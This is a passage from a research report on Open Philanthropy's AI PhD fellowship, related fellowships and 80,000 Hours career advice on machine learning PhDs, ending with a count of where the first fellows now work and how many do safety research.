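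One pair of fellows shows the growth Dewey hoped for. Chris Maddison was in the first class, and when Open Philanthropy chose Dami Choi for the third in 2020, he was co-supervising her at Toronto. In the previous section's example, a student who began a PhD in 2018 would not see their first doctoral student graduate until 2030. Maddison was much quicker because, when he received the fellowship, he was already near the end of his doctorate and working as a research scientist at DeepMind.

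### How long each fellow had left

Like Maddison, Noam Brown entered the first class with an established record. He had built Libratus, the first AI to beat top professionals at no-limit poker. Michael Janner, in the same class, had not yet finished his bachelor's degree.

Fourteen of the 41 biographies give the fellow's exact stage. Six fellows had not yet begun their PhDs, three were in the first year, four were in the second and one, Adam Gleave, was in the fifth. The other biographies describe the fellow only as a PhD student, so an average can't be calculated. But the range is wide enough that "a five-year fellowship" is misleading about how long Open Philanthropy had to wait.

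Gleave became a fellow in April 2022, within months of finishing his fifth year. Under the original rule, his funding would have ended soon after it started, so he probably benefited from the newer terms that allowed renewal. Aditi Raghunathan, a second-year student in 2018, was the sort of person Dewey had described, with the skills already in place and about three years to go. Janner could expect to finish in 2023. Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein, who joined in 2022 before starting at Berkeley, could expect to finish in 2027 on a five-year schedule, after all three cut-off dates used here. Cassidy Laidlaw, also in the 2022 class, delayed starting the fellowship until 2023.

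Fellows could publish before these dates, but Open Philanthropy still committed the most money to the students furthest from independent work. It paid every fellow to the end of the fifth year, so an incoming student received five years of support and a third-year student at most about three. That made sense if the funder wanted to influence people early and had decades to wait. If the work had to be done by the late 2020s, the same money would have achieved more by supporting students who were nearly finished, provided they were willing to work on alignment.

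### From reliability to alignment

Some of the interests described in the seven biographies from 2018 were close to Open Philanthropy's suggested topics, though none of the biographies contains the word "alignment" or a related form such as "aligned". Raghunathan wanted to make machine learning systems provably reliable against adversaries. Felix Berkenkamp worked on robots that could learn safely in uncertain surroundings, with theoretical guarantees. Fong worked on explaining the internal representations of neural networks, and Jon Gauthier hoped to specify better objectives for systems that understand language. Maddison's tools for inference and optimisation, Janner's work on flexible problem-solving and Brown's work on strategic reasoning had a less obvious connection to the topics.

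One biography in each of the next three classes mentions alignment. In 2019 Smitha Milli wanted to make machine learning systems more value-aligned, in 2020 Dan Hendrycks planned to measure how well models aligned with human values, and in 2021 Collin Burns hoped to make AI systems more trustworthy and aligned. Other fellows described related problems in different terms. Ethan Perez, for instance, was looking for ways to train systems to answer questions that people cannot.

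Seven of the eleven biographies from 2022 mention alignment. Lauro Langosco named AI alignment as his main research interest. Jenner wanted methods that would still work on arbitrarily powerful future systems. Zhijing Jin divided her research into "inner" alignment, which concerns whether a model actually adopts the goal it is trained on, and "outer" alignment, which concerns whether that goal is the right one. A few of the seven used the word more loosely. Qian Huang, for example, wrote about aligning machine reasoning with human reasoning. Gleave and Treutlein described work on learned goals without using the word.

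Part of the change came from the Future of Life Institute, which accepted only students working on existential safety, its term for preventing AI from causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Four of the five fellows whose costs it shared use the word "alignment" or a related form. But so do three of the six whom Open Philanthropy funded alone, compared with one in five the year before. Part of the change was probably also in wording, because "alignment" was a much more familiar term in machine learning by 2022 and students could now use it for research they would once have described differently. Even so, some fellows in the last class said their goal was to solve alignment, which nobody in the first class had said.

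### The end of the scheme

The fellowship ended with the 2022 class. Open Philanthropy's grants database contains no later award, and by 2023 the fellowship was missing from the organisation's list of programmes open to applicants. Open Philanthropy did not publish a reason.

Staff changes are the most likely explanation. Dewey and Olsson both left in 2021. Bergal ran the final round alongside other grants and then moved full-time to a different team. In *AMA* (2023), an online question-and-answer session, Open Philanthropy staff said it had been hard to replace the two original grantmakers because people with the right technical background tended to prefer research to grantmaking. Ajeya Cotra, the forecaster, took over alignment grants in late 2022. A year later, her team had closed most of its old programmes and was building new ones almost from scratch.

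Shorter timelines may also have contributed. The next call for applications would have gone out in October 2022, two months after Cotra moved her median forecast from about 2050 to about 2040. But a forecast of 2040 still left enough time for a PhD, and nobody at Open Philanthropy publicly connected the two.

The organisation did explain why it closed a similar programme. The Century Fellowship paid people early in their careers at least $100,000 a year for two years to work on whatever they thought would most help the long-term future. Applications closed in September 2023. According to Coefficient Giving's *The Century Fellowship*, staff had come to prefer, "in almost all cases", grants that were shorter or tied to specific activities. A doctoral fellowship lasting up to five years, with a free choice of topic, fits that preference even less well. But staff described the decision as mainly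 specific to the Century Fellowship, and the AI fellowship had made its last awards more than a year earlier, so this doesn't establish why the AI fellowship ended.

Open Philanthropy kept paying for some doctorates. Its career development and transition funding, open to applicants in 2023, covers graduate study as well as unpaid internships and independent study. Coefficient Giving gives the example of a final-year undergraduate who wants to take a machine learning PhD to do technical research on AI risk. That student has to explain how the degree will help, whereas under the fellowship Open Philanthropy had been willing to choose excellent researchers first and let them work out what to do.

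Most of Open Philanthropy's later technical spending had a more specific purpose. In 2025 its *A Call for AI Safety Research* invited proposals in listed research areas, with about $40 million to spend over five months. The five classes of fellows had together cost less than a quarter of that.

### The Vitalik Buterin and Cooperative AI fellowships

Two other organisations set up similar PhD fellowships. The Future of Life Institute named its scheme after Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, and describes it in *Technical PhD Fellowships*. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a British charity, funds doctoral research on how AI systems and people can cooperate.

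| | Open Philanthropy AI Fellowship | Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship | Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of support | To the fifth year of the PhD; later up to five years, renewable | Five years, with extensions possible | Up to three years |
| Living costs per year | $40,000 | $40,000 in the US, UK and Canada | For exceptional candidates, a top-up to as much as $40,000 |
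| Topic | Any in AI | AI existential safety | Cooperation problems involving AI |
| Latest known deadline | 29 October 2021 | 21 November 2025 | 16 November 2025 |
| Position in December 2026 | Closed | Paused for review | Second round over |

The Buterin fellowship copied Open Philanthropy's package almost exactly, including the $10,000 for research, and also refunded shortlisted applicants' fees for applying to up to five PhD programmes. But its purpose was much narrower. Research on reducing bias in court decisions, preventing self-driving car crashes or making AI more capable did not qualify unless it was part of a coherent plan for reducing existential risk. Several members of Open Philanthropy's first class would have struggled to meet that condition.

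In its 2022 announcement, Open Philanthropy mistakenly called the five fellows it shared with the institute "Postdoctoral" fellows, but the institute lists all five as winners of its PhD award. The institute named eight fellows in its first class, three in 2023, and two in each of the next two years, for a total of 15.

By the latest round, the Future of Life Institute was also trying to influence where its fellows worked afterwards. It considers it harmful to work, even on a safety team, at a company that is racing to build AGI and not pushing for strong, binding regulation. Its examples include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Fellows had to agree that if they joined such a company within two years of finishing, they would give half their gross pay, including stock, to a charity that both they and the institute accepted. The institute wanted a research community without financial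 conflicts of interest. However, some able students may refuse the fellowship because they expect to do their best alignment work at one of these companies. Open Philanthropy had let its fellows decide for themselves whether to work there.

The institute is not accepting fellowship applications this autumn. It says it is reconsidering the direction of the programme and has no timetable for a decision.

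The Cooperative AI fellowship is more closely tied to a project. Applicants submit a two-page research proposal, and the foundation renews funding each year only if the student still works on cooperative AI, though project details may change. The foundation prefers problems in which the parties have different goals, such as preventing severe conflicts between AI systems. It generally excludes work on making a single AI system do what a single person wants, which covers much of alignment research. It also discourages projects that depend heavily on features of current AI systems that may soon change, which makes three years of research hard to plan.

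Students who already have a stipend can still apply. Someone with $25,000 a year could receive another $15,000. This lets the foundation support more people than it could by paying every fellow in full. According to *PhD Fellowship, Cooperative AI (2026)*, an online listing for the second round, fellows also receive yearly budgets for conferences and computing, early access to new AI models where available, and travel funding for the foundation's events. That round was for students already enrolled or hoping to start in 2026. The foundation planned to announce its decisions in January and gave no date for a third round.

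## Career advice that recommended a machine learning PhD, 2015 to 2022

Students worried about AI often decided to take a PhD with help from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on how to do good with their careers. Its name refers to the number of hours in a working life of about 40 years. Between 2015 and 2021 it generally recommended a machine learning PhD to people who wanted to lead alignment research, though it always said that some could do without one. From 2018 it also gave programmers detailed instructions for getting into the field within months.

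### The first guides

80,000 Hours' *How to pursue a career in research to lower the risks* (2015) described a PhD as "a natural next step" that people could sometimes skip. It drew on conversations with leading academics, the head of MIRI and managers at AI companies. It called some research organisations, particularly those with strong academic ties, "talent constrained" because they found good researchers scarcer than money. It warned that this shortage was recent and might reverse.

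It suggested that people interested in technical work ask themselves whether they could do well in a top-20 PhD or master's programme in computer science or mathematics. It also warned that the work was professionally risky because most academics did not yet take the subject seriously, but said that anyone who later gave up would still have good options in the technology industry.

Eight months later, Leike (2016) gave firmer advice in *AI safety syllabus*, telling undergraduates that a PhD was "generally an excellent idea" and that employers usually required researchers to have one. Jan Leike had studied machine learning at the Australian National University. Dewey, who proposed Open Philanthropy's fellowship a year later, contributed to the syllabus or commented on it.

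Leike set out a plan of study from the undergraduate degree to the PhD. He listed textbooks, often chapter by chapter, on subjects from statistics to game theory. He advised undergraduates to prefer harder courses to easier ones and to choose a thesis more for its supervisor than its topic. He said students should publish at least one paper at an international conference by the end of a master's degree, even if that delayed the degree. During the PhD, they should first become expert in an area of AI and then turn to safety, for example in the last one or two years.

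A student on a five-year PhD would therefore spend three or four years on other research first, the kind of delay Wage had objected to. Leike mentioned a faster option, Google's year-long AI residency, but he thought it was harder to get into than a top graduate school.

### Batty's case for the degree

Richard Batty set out the reasons for taking a PhD most fully in June 2017, in 80,000 Hours' *Machine Learning PhDs*. He wrote for anyone with a quantitative background who wanted to do good, including people with no particular interest in AI risk. 80,000 Hours labelled the review a shallow investigation. Batty based most of it on conversations with people who had taken or were taking the degree, and on a professor's online guide.

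Batty thought machine learning might be the most important technology of the next decade, and few people understood it. 80,000 Hours scored the development of AI highest among the world's problems, so he expected most graduates to do the most good by working on it, in technical safety research or in policy. They could also apply their skills to other problems. Scientists at Johns Hopkins, for instance, had built a system that could identify patients at high risk of septic shock hours before standard screening did. Graduates who found no such work could take a well-paid job and donate part of the salary, which for the median machine learning engineer was $150,000 in 2017. Batty also thought students would enjoy the freedom and intellectual interest of research.

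The PhD was fairly safe to recommend to strangers because the degree had so many uses. A student who was wrong about AI risk, or turned out to be bad at alignment research, would still have a valuable qualification.

Batty warned that many doctoral students struggle with isolation and with organising their own work. A PhD takes four to six years on low pay, and he thought students who dropped out lost most of its value. Competition was also growing. About 700 people had signed up for MIT's introductory machine learning course, and the professor set preliminary homework to make some of them leave.

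American programmes were longer than British ones because they began with two years of classes, but British universities often wanted a master's degree first. Batty also thought a completed paper mattered so much for admission that students should delay finishing their previous degree to write one.

He listed lost pay and the risk of dropping out as drawbacks of this time for the student, but not the possibility that AI would advance so quickly that the student would graduate too late to influence it.

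### Leike on the shortage of researchers

By 2018 Leike was a research scientist on DeepMind's technical safety team. That March, Robert Wiblin, research director of 80,000 Hours, interviewed him about careers for the organisation's podcast. The episode was titled *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018).

Leike recommended a machine learning PhD because that was "where we are currently the most talent constrained". His team wanted to hire more people with that degree or equivalent experience, but too few of them were excited about safety. He thought the shortage of people was so much worse than the shortage of money that he wouldn't worry about bringing in more funding. MIRI's kind of research called for a different background, such as a PhD in logic, but Leike believed the shortage of people with that background was less severe.

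He said employers wanted a set of research skills rather than the degree itself, and that a PhD was a reliable way to acquire them. In his experience, people who tried independent safety research early on were usually unsuccessful. He thought many were in too much of a hurry to work on safety, and advised them to build their skills first and switch when they felt confident, perhaps late in the PhD or after it.

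Leike was a good source on what DeepMind wanted in 2018, and he was also recruiting for it. But listeners who had not yet started a PhD could not help his team for several years, so his advice depended on the shortage lasting. He also told them that there were many easy discoveries for people already in the field, but other researchers might have made many of those by the time a listener finished a PhD.

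He was more reassuring than Batty on one point, that starting a PhD was less of a commitment than its full length suggested. Students could leave an American programme with a master's degree after about two years, and top industrial labs had hired some people halfway through their PhDs.

### Career capital

Leike urged listeners to focus on their "career capital", 80,000 Hours' term for whatever people acquire early in a career that helps them achieve more later. Benjamin Todd's *Career capital* (2021) lists skills, connections, credentials and money. Todd's impression was that most people have little impact in their first couple of jobs, and that productivity in most fields peaks between the ages of 40 and 50. If so, a young person may do more good over a lifetime by choosing the job that teaches the most than the one that helps people immediately.

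80,000 Hours' career guide had covered the same question since 2014. In its seventh part, *Which jobs put you in the best long-term position?*, staff noted that incomes usually peak when people are in their 40s. They took this as a sign that most people need around 20 years to reach their maximum productivity.

A career that peaks between 40 and 50 leaves little time if transformative AI arrives early. Someone who was 22 in 2018 will reach 40, the start of Todd's peak decade, in 2036. Open Philanthropy had estimated at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by that year. If it arrives in about 2050, Cotra's 2020 median, the same person will be 54 and will have had the whole decade to use what they learned. If it arrives in 2026, they will be only 30, and a credential that would have led to a senior post at 45 will have been of little use.

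The age figures may not fit alignment research well, though. Income depends on seniority as well as productivity, and 80,000 Hours itself put the peak in pure mathematics and theoretical physics at around 30. Alignment was also so new in 2018 that hardly anyone had 20 years' experience of it. Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt were early in their careers when Karnofsky relied on their technical advice.

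A job in a good research group provides skills, colleagues and a reputation sooner than a PhD does, so building career capital is not always a reason to choose a PhD.

### The engineering route

Wiblin presented that alternative to his audience in November 2018 in *PhD or programming?* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), an interview with two engineers who had left doctoral programmes. Catherine Olsson, who later helped select Open Philanthropy's 2020 fellows, had spent three years on a PhD in computational neuroscience at New York University. She found the work solitary and slow, left with a master's degree, and became a software engineer at OpenAI and then a research software engineer at Google Brain. Daniel Ziegler had left a machine learning PhD at Stanford after two weeks.

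Ziegler had studied computer science at MIT, where he helped prove that a file system would never lose data, but he had done almost no machine learning. At Stanford he realised how much he had to catch up on. He also had no research idea of his own that he thought would make a real difference to safety. A medical scare that turned out to be a false alarm added to the stress, and he took leave to think again.

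After a couple of months of small projects, Ziegler asked Dario Amodei, who led OpenAI's safety team, how to prepare for a job there. Amodei sent him a list of about 50 papers on reinforcement learning with neural networks. Ziegler and a housemate read 20 to 30 of them. They also implemented several of the algorithms, testing each on easy problems before harder ones such as Atari games. Some weeks they worked 12 hours a day. They spent one entire week looking for a bug that came from a fault in Google's TensorFlow software.

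After about six weeks of this, compared with the six years the PhD might have taken, Ziegler applied to OpenAI and MIRI, and both offered him a job. He joined OpenAI in May 2018 as the safety team's first research engineer.

80,000 Hours used that comparison to promote the episode, but it makes the short route look better than it was. Ziegler already had a strong computer science degree, and his six weeks of preparation qualified him to carry out other people's ideas, whereas a PhD is meant to teach students to develop their own. He said that he had also hoped to do useful safety research during the doctorate, so not all six years would have been preparation. He admitted that his grasp of the basics was still shaky at the interviews, that he had been lucky, and that most people would probably need longer.

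Still, he was useful almost immediately. He turned ideas into working experiments, which gave Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving, then researchers on the team, more time to think about the ideas. He believed that if OpenAI hadn't hired him, the team would have had one fewer engineer for at least six months.

Olsson wrote the guide *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (80,000 Hours, 2018) to accompany the interview. She said some safety teams might immediately hire readers who had a technical degree and could pass a Google software engineering interview. For jobs that involved machine learning, they would need at least 200 hours of focused practice (five full-time weeks), and probably more if they had little experience. She advised them to send their study plan to the team they hoped to join, because outsiders often wasted time on long reading lists.

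In the interview, Olsson guessed that most software developers could make the change if they had the time and money to retrain. Ziegler knew of good engineers who had tried working on OpenAI's safety team and found machine learning too frustrating. The teams could also take on only a limited number of people. Olsson said her group at Google had plenty of work for newcomers but too few experienced people to train them.

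Neither Olsson nor Ziegler thought the engineering route should replace the PhD. Olsson recommended a doctorate to people who needed several years with an excellent mentor, or who had a project of their own and wanted the time and computing power to pursue it. Some safety questions were so poorly understood that engineers couldn't yet help with them. Olsson thought even a PhD in an unrelated part of theoretical computer science could be good preparation, and Ziegler pointed out that Christiano had taken that path.

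Other advisers soon gave similar encouragement. Ryan Carey, who sometimes coached people for 80,000 Hours, thought that software engineers who wanted to work on safety could often realistically become research engineers. Bye (2019) reports in *Ryan Carey on how to transition from being a software engineer* that he thought someone with a couple of years at Google and an interest in AI had a fair chance of getting into a top lab. In February 2022, 80,000 Hours added a note to Olsson's guide saying that the need for engineers now seemed even greater, and that they needed less knowledge of AI safety than she had implied.

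### The 2021 review and the missing deadline

80,000 Hours had by then combined the two routes in a single career review, which its co-founder posted on the Effective Altruism Forum as *AI Safety researcher career review* (Todd, 2021). The usual first step was still "a PhD in machine learning at a good school". Many of the best research posts were at DeepMind and academic centres, which were likely to require one. The review suggested that readers judge their chances partly by whether they could get into a top-five graduate school, though it did not make this a requirement. This was a much higher standard than the top 20 suggested in 2015. People who preferred engineering could take a master's degree or train in industry.

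The review also profiled Olsson, Ziegler and Chris Olah, all of whom had entered the field without finishing a PhD. Olah had no undergraduate degree either. They may have been included because their careers were unusual, but their profiles also showed readers that a PhD, the usual first step, was optional.

The table gives each main text's horizon, meaning how soon its writers or speakers expected powerful AI. The last column shows when a reader would finish a five-year PhD started in the autumn of the year after the text appeared.

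| Text | Date | Horizon | End of PhD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours, first career review | December 2015 | None given | 2021 |
| Leike, syllabus | August 2016 | None given | 2022 |
| 80,000 Hours, review of PhDs | June 2017 | "the coming decades" | 2023 |
| Wiblin and Harris, interview with Leike | March 2018 | None given | 2024 |
| Wiblin and Harris, interview with engineers | November 2018 | Ziegler: perhaps "not all that much time" | 2024 |
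| 80,000 Hours, guide for engineers | November 2018 | None given | 2024 |
| Todd, second career review | November 2021 | "the next few decades" | 2027 |

In 2015, 80,000 Hours left others to make the case for working on AI risk, including Karnofsky's team, which had published a report on the subject that August. In 2017 Wiblin wrote in the organisation's own profile of the problem that a growing number of experts expected machines to become far more intelligent than people during the 21st century, a forecast a student could accept and still see no reason to hurry.

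None of the texts in the table compares the length of a PhD with a forecast. This omission did little harm in 2016 and 2017, because readers who acted at once could graduate by about 2023. It mattered more in November 2021. A reader who took the PhD advice then would finish around 2027, after all three cut-off dates used here, and would need several more years to become a research lead. "The next few decades" was a fair summary of published forecasts, but Open Philanthropy had given a 10% chance by 2036, only nine years after such a reader would graduate.

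Since 2018, 80,000 Hours had been describing a route that took months, which was a good option for people worried about short timelines. But it presented the choice mainly as a matter of aptitude and taste. In a review, Todd recommended engineering as an alternative for people who didn't want to be research scientists, and did not mention that it was also a hedge against AI arriving early.

In August 2023, Tyler Johnston suggested in a comment on the forum copy of the review that 80,000 Hours discuss the opportunity cost of starting a PhD "given plausible AI timelines". Johnston quoted Leike, who had come to doubt that new PhD students would have enough time and told them to work on the problem instead.

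### How many people followed the advice

80,000 Hours reached people who were choosing careers in alignment, but its figures do not show how many took a PhD because of it. On its syllabus and PhD pages, it said it had helped "dozens of people" make plans and find academic mentors. According to Todd, by November 2021 it had advised more than 100 people on the path to AI safety research, several of whom worked at leading centres. 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to reduce risks from AI*, a page online in 2024, raised the total to more than 1,000 people helped to move into work on AI risk.

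The largest figure covers work on AI risk in general. None of the three figures separates people who started a PhD from people who became engineers, or includes an estimate of what they would have done without the advice. In the November 2018 podcast, Wiblin asked listeners to report any change in their plans through a survey, and explained that donors had to know 80,000 Hours was changing careers to keep funding it. People whose plans had changed had more reason to reply than people who had ignored the advice.

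Some of the influence was harmful. According to *The career and the community*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, the phrase "talent-constrained" was very misleading. Talented people, especially recent graduates without much work experience, took it to mean that organisations in the movement needed them. They failed to find jobs there and became disillusioned. 80,000 Hours published a blog post to correct the misunderstanding. The essay concerns jobs across the movement, but the same confusion was possible in alignment, where DeepMind was short of people who had already finished their training.

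## Where the 41 fellows went

In March 2018, Leike described DeepMind's shortage of trained safety researchers. Open Philanthropy named its first AI fellows two months later. More than eight years on, most of the early fellows have settled into research or company jobs, and few of those jobs are mainly about safety.

This count of the jobs fellows took after their award covers 15 of the 41: all seven from 2018, everyone from 2019 except Smitha Milli, and Dami Choi from 2020. All 15 have finished or left their doctorates. One, Choi, works mainly on AI safety. Seven do research on the reliability, fairness or theory of machine learning. Four build AI systems or run AI companies, two work on other subjects, and one has no current job on record.

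These results should not be extrapolated to all 41 fellows, because the other 26 were more interested in alignment from the start. Ten of the 26 mentioned alignment in the biography Open Philanthropy published with the award, while none of the 15 did. The 26 also include some of the fellowship's best-known safety researchers. Dan Hendrycks co-founded the Center for AI Safety, Adam Gleave co-founded the research nonprofit FAR.AI, and Ethan Perez joined Anthropic to work on safety. With Choi, that makes at least four safety researchers among the 41. The tables leave out Hendrycks, Gleave and Perez because placing someone at three cut-off dates requires a dated career history.

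### How the count sorts people

Each fellow is in one of five groups, based on the latest job on record and how the fellow or the employer describes the work.

- Safety research means that the main aim of the job is to prevent serious harm from AI or to make AI systems do what people intend. The employer can be a company, nonprofit, university or government. A job at a company that also has a safety team doesn't qualify by itself.
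- Research on reliability, fairness or the theory of learning is mostly academic. It may help with safety, but that isn't its main stated purpose.
- The third group consists of people who mainly build more capable AI or run an AI company.
- "Other" covers people whose main subject is something else, such as neuroscience or robotics.
- "Not found" means that no job after the PhD is on record.

A fellow's training ends when they complete the PhD or leave it for full-time work. The table gives the number of years from the award to the first job after training. If that job's start date is missing, the table uses the year of the degree instead.

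| Fellow | Class | End of PhD | First job afterwards | Years from award | Latest job on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felix Berkenkamp | 2018 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Research scientist, Bosch |
| Noam Brown | 2018 | 2020 | Researcher, Meta | 2 | Researcher, OpenAI |
| Ruth Fong | 2018 | 2020 | Teaching faculty, Princeton | 3 | Same |
| Jon Gauthier | 2018 | About 2023 | Postdoc, UC San Francisco | 5 | Same |
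| Michael Janner | 2018 | After autumn 2022 | Probably OpenAI | Unknown | Researcher, OpenAI |
| Chris Maddison | 2018 | 2020 | Assistant professor, Toronto | 2 | Same |
| Aditi Raghunathan | 2018 | 2021 | Postdoc, Berkeley | 3 | Assistant professor, Carnegie Mellon |
| Julius Adebayo | 2019 | 2022 | Postdoc, Prescient Design | 3 | Co-founder, Guide Labs |
| Aidan Gomez | 2019 | Paused to start a company | Co-founder, Cohere | 0 | Chief executive, Cohere |
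| Andrew Ilyas | 2019 | About 2024 | Research fellow, Stanford | 5 | Assistant professor, Carnegie Mellon |
| Pratyusha Kalluri | 2019 | By 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Siddharth Karamcheti | 2019 | 2025 | Unclear | About 6 | Assistant professor, Georgia Tech |
| Lydia Liu | 2019 | 2022 | Postdoc, Cornell | 3 | Assistant professor, Princeton |
| Max Simchowitz | 2019 | 2021 | Postdoc, MIT | 2 | Assistant professor, Carnegie Mellon |
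| Dami Choi | 2020 | By 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Technical staff, Transluce |

### Reliability, fairness and theory

Raghunathan is the hardest of the academics to classify. She finished at Stanford in 2021, spent a year as a postdoc at Berkeley and started at Carnegie Mellon in 2022. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, says in its profile *Aditi Raghunathan* that she builds robust machine learning systems with guarantees for use in the real world. The machine learning podcast TWIML, in *Aditi Raghunathan*, says she aims to find out why the most advanced models fail and to improve their "reliability and safety", which is closer to alignment. She is counted under reliability because both descriptions cover failures of any kind, including harmless ones.

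According to her Princeton University profile, Ruth Fong studies how to understand AI models after training and how to design models that people can interpret from the start. She also does a lot of teaching, including introductory courses. Interpretability was one of Open Philanthropy's suggested topics, and many alignment researchers work on it. But people also use it to debug medical software or explain loan decisions, and Fong's profile doesn't single out safety as the purpose of her research.

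Berkenkamp is the only person in this group who works outside a university. In 2024 Bosch's *Our People* listed him as a research scientist whose interests included safe exploration, or letting a system learn by trial and error without breaking preset limits. A robot arm, for example, has to find better ways to move without hitting anyone. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* also included safe exploration among its problems. The bibliography *Felix Berkenkamp* lists at least 35 papers up to 2025, including one from that year on reinforcement learning, so he was probably still doing much the same work.

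The remaining four are further from safety. Liu works on the theory of machine learning and algorithmic decision-making. The emphasis is on social impact and welfare, according to Princeton University's *Lydia Liu*. Simchowitz studied learning problems that unfold over time, then spent three years as a postdoc with MIT's Robot Locomotion Group. His CV, *Max Simchowitz*, gives January 2025 as the start of his job at Carnegie Mellon.

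Ilyas has studied how training data, algorithms and the setting in which people use a model affect its performance. Stanford University's *A new Stein Fellow for 2024* announced his first job after MIT and his plan to look for general principles for building predictable, reliable systems. The evidence for his present job is weaker because it comes from an unpublished Wikipedia article, *Draft:Andrew Ilyas*.

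Maddison wants to know how the structure of real-world data affects what AI systems learn to do in training. He writes in *Chris J. Maddison* that he also plans to develop systems that learn from less data and to build AI for medicine and biology. These plans could put him among people who make AI more capable, but he is counted under theory because he works at a university and much of his research is about understanding how systems learn. The University of Toronto lists him as on leave.

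### Companies

Two fellows from the first class work at OpenAI. Brown was still at FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory, at the end of 2022. In February 2023, Imbue's *Noam Brown, FAIR* (2023) introduced him as a member of the team behind CICERO, a system that played the strategy game Diplomacy at a human level. At OpenAI he does research on making AI more capable, which he describes as work on multi-step reasoning, self-play and systems with several agents. In *RL for LLMs*, a Stanford lecture, Brown (2026) explained how developers can improve a model by letting it compute for longer before it answers, as well as by training it on more data.

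Janner's homepage lists his research as large language models, reinforcement learning and ChatGPT (Janner, in *Michael Janner*). Reinforcement learning on ChatGPT could include alignment work, since companies use it to make models follow instructions. But he mentions neither alignment nor safety, so he is counted with Brown. His page still listed the same job in March 2026.

Gomez is the only one of the 15 known to have interrupted a PhD for a company. In 2019, the year he became a fellow, he co-founded Cohere, which sells language models to businesses and had more than 450 employees by 2025. He paused his studies at Oxford years before he would have finished, and appears to have received the degree in 2024.

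His choice of subject was consistent with Open Philanthropy's 2019 biography of him, which described him as looking for ways to scale neural networks "towards trillions of parameters" while taking a humanist view of the risks of machine learning.

Adebayo first spent about a year as a postdoc at Prescient Design, a drug-discovery group within Genentech. He says in *Julius Adebayo* that he then co-founded Guide Labs to build AI systems that people can audit and steer. MIT News reported that by 2026 the company had released a language model whose output users can trace back to its training data. Guide Labs calls itself a "product-focused research company" and warns that explanations of unchecked models can mislead people. The count puts Adebayo in the company group because he runs an AI company, but his work has more to do with oversight than the work of the other three.

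### Other subjects and an unknown job

Gauthier moved from AI towards neuroscience. When he won the fellowship, he expected to work with Open Philanthropy on more interpretable and robust language systems and to discuss the short- and long-term risks of AI. He now builds computer models of how people understand and produce speech and uses them to explain brain activity. He joined the Chang Lab at the University of California, San Francisco, in September 2023 and was still there in July 2026.

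Siddharth Karamcheti works on robots that learn to cooperate with people. Georgia Tech's page *Siddharth Karamcheti* also lists a recent industry job leading research on autonomy, but it's unclear whether that came before or after his PhD. He wants robots to assist people, and in Georgia Tech's *Incoming Professor Envisions World of Humans and Robots Working Together* he objected that videos of household robots rarely show a person near them. As a student he hoped to build agents that would act safely, but his current work is mainly robotics.

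Kalluri completed a PhD at Stanford. She writes about how AI concentrates power in a few institutions, and wants people outside them to be able to understand and change the technology. Paul & Daisy Soros Fellowships' *About Pratyusha Kalluri* describes the same aim but lists no employer since the PhD. Counted by subject alone, she would fit best with the fairness researchers.

### The one safety researcher

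Choi works at Transluce, a nonprofit that develops tools for understanding and overseeing AI systems. Jacob Steinhardt, Karnofsky's former adviser, co-founded it. In 2020, when it announced the award, Open Philanthropy described Choi's plans to make neural network training faster, more reliable and more interpretable, only part of which was close to alignment.

The evidence for Choi's job is Maddison's list of former students, which gives a title but no project, so Choi counts as a safety researcher because of Transluce's purpose. Requiring proof of individual safety research would exclude Choi and reduce the number of safety researchers among the 15 to zero.

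### The totals and the borderline cases

The totals by class use each fellow's latest job on record. "Not traced" means only that the count does not cover the person, who may be easy or hard to find.

| Class | Safety | Reliability, fairness or theory | More capable AI or running an AI company | Other | Not found | Not traced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2019 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
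| 2020 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| 2021 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 2022 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| All | 1 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 26 |

Raghunathan, Fong, Berkenkamp and Adebayo could reasonably move into the safety column. If all four did, the safety count would rise from one to five, a third of the people traced. Reliability would fall from seven to four and companies from four to three. The result depends a good deal on whether research that makes ordinary AI systems more reliable or easier to understand counts as safety research.

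Moving people in the other direction matters less. Maddison and Karamcheti could go in the company column because both want AI systems to do more than they can now. That column would then grow from four people to six and include academics. No reasonable sorting puts most of the 15 in safety research.

### How long the fellows took

Ten fellows have dates good enough to measure the time from the award to the first job after the PhD. The median is three years for all ten, and also for the five from 2018 and the five from 2019 separately. There is no figure for Choi, so there is none for 2020. Including Gomez, who started his company in the year of his award, leaves the median at three. So does leaving out Brown, whose graduation year comes only from Weekday's *Noam Brown*, a profile on a recruitment site. If Berkenkamp, Janner, Kalluri and Choi all took five years or more, the median would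 rise to four.

The wait was short because most of these people were well into their PhDs when Open Philanthropy chose them. Seven of the ten took two or three years. The three chosen in their first year or before they had started, Gauthier, Ilyas and Karamcheti, took five or six.

The length of the PhD can be estimated for six fellows. Maddison took four years, Raghunathan five, and Gauthier, Ilyas, Karamcheti and Simchowitz about six each, so the usual assumption of five years is slightly too short for this group. If the three people in Open Philanthropy's last class who had not yet begun a PhD also took about six years, they would finish in 2028, although one of them, Cynthia Chen, chose a programme in Switzerland that may be shorter than an American one.

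The two years listed for Maddison in the table are only the time he took to become a professor. According to his CV, he began both his doctorate and his job at DeepMind in 2016, so he was doing professional research throughout the PhD.

### The three cut-off dates

The next table shows the status of the same 15 people at each date. The "wider definition" also counts the four borderline cases as safety research, but only after they had finished training and begun that work. Some counts are ranges because some dates are missing.

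| | End of 2022 | End of 2024 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished or left the PhD | 8 | 11 | 15 |
| Still in training, or probably so | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Date unclear | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Out of training and mainly in safety research | 0 | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| Out of training and in safety research, wider definition | 2 or 3 | 4 or 5 | 5 |

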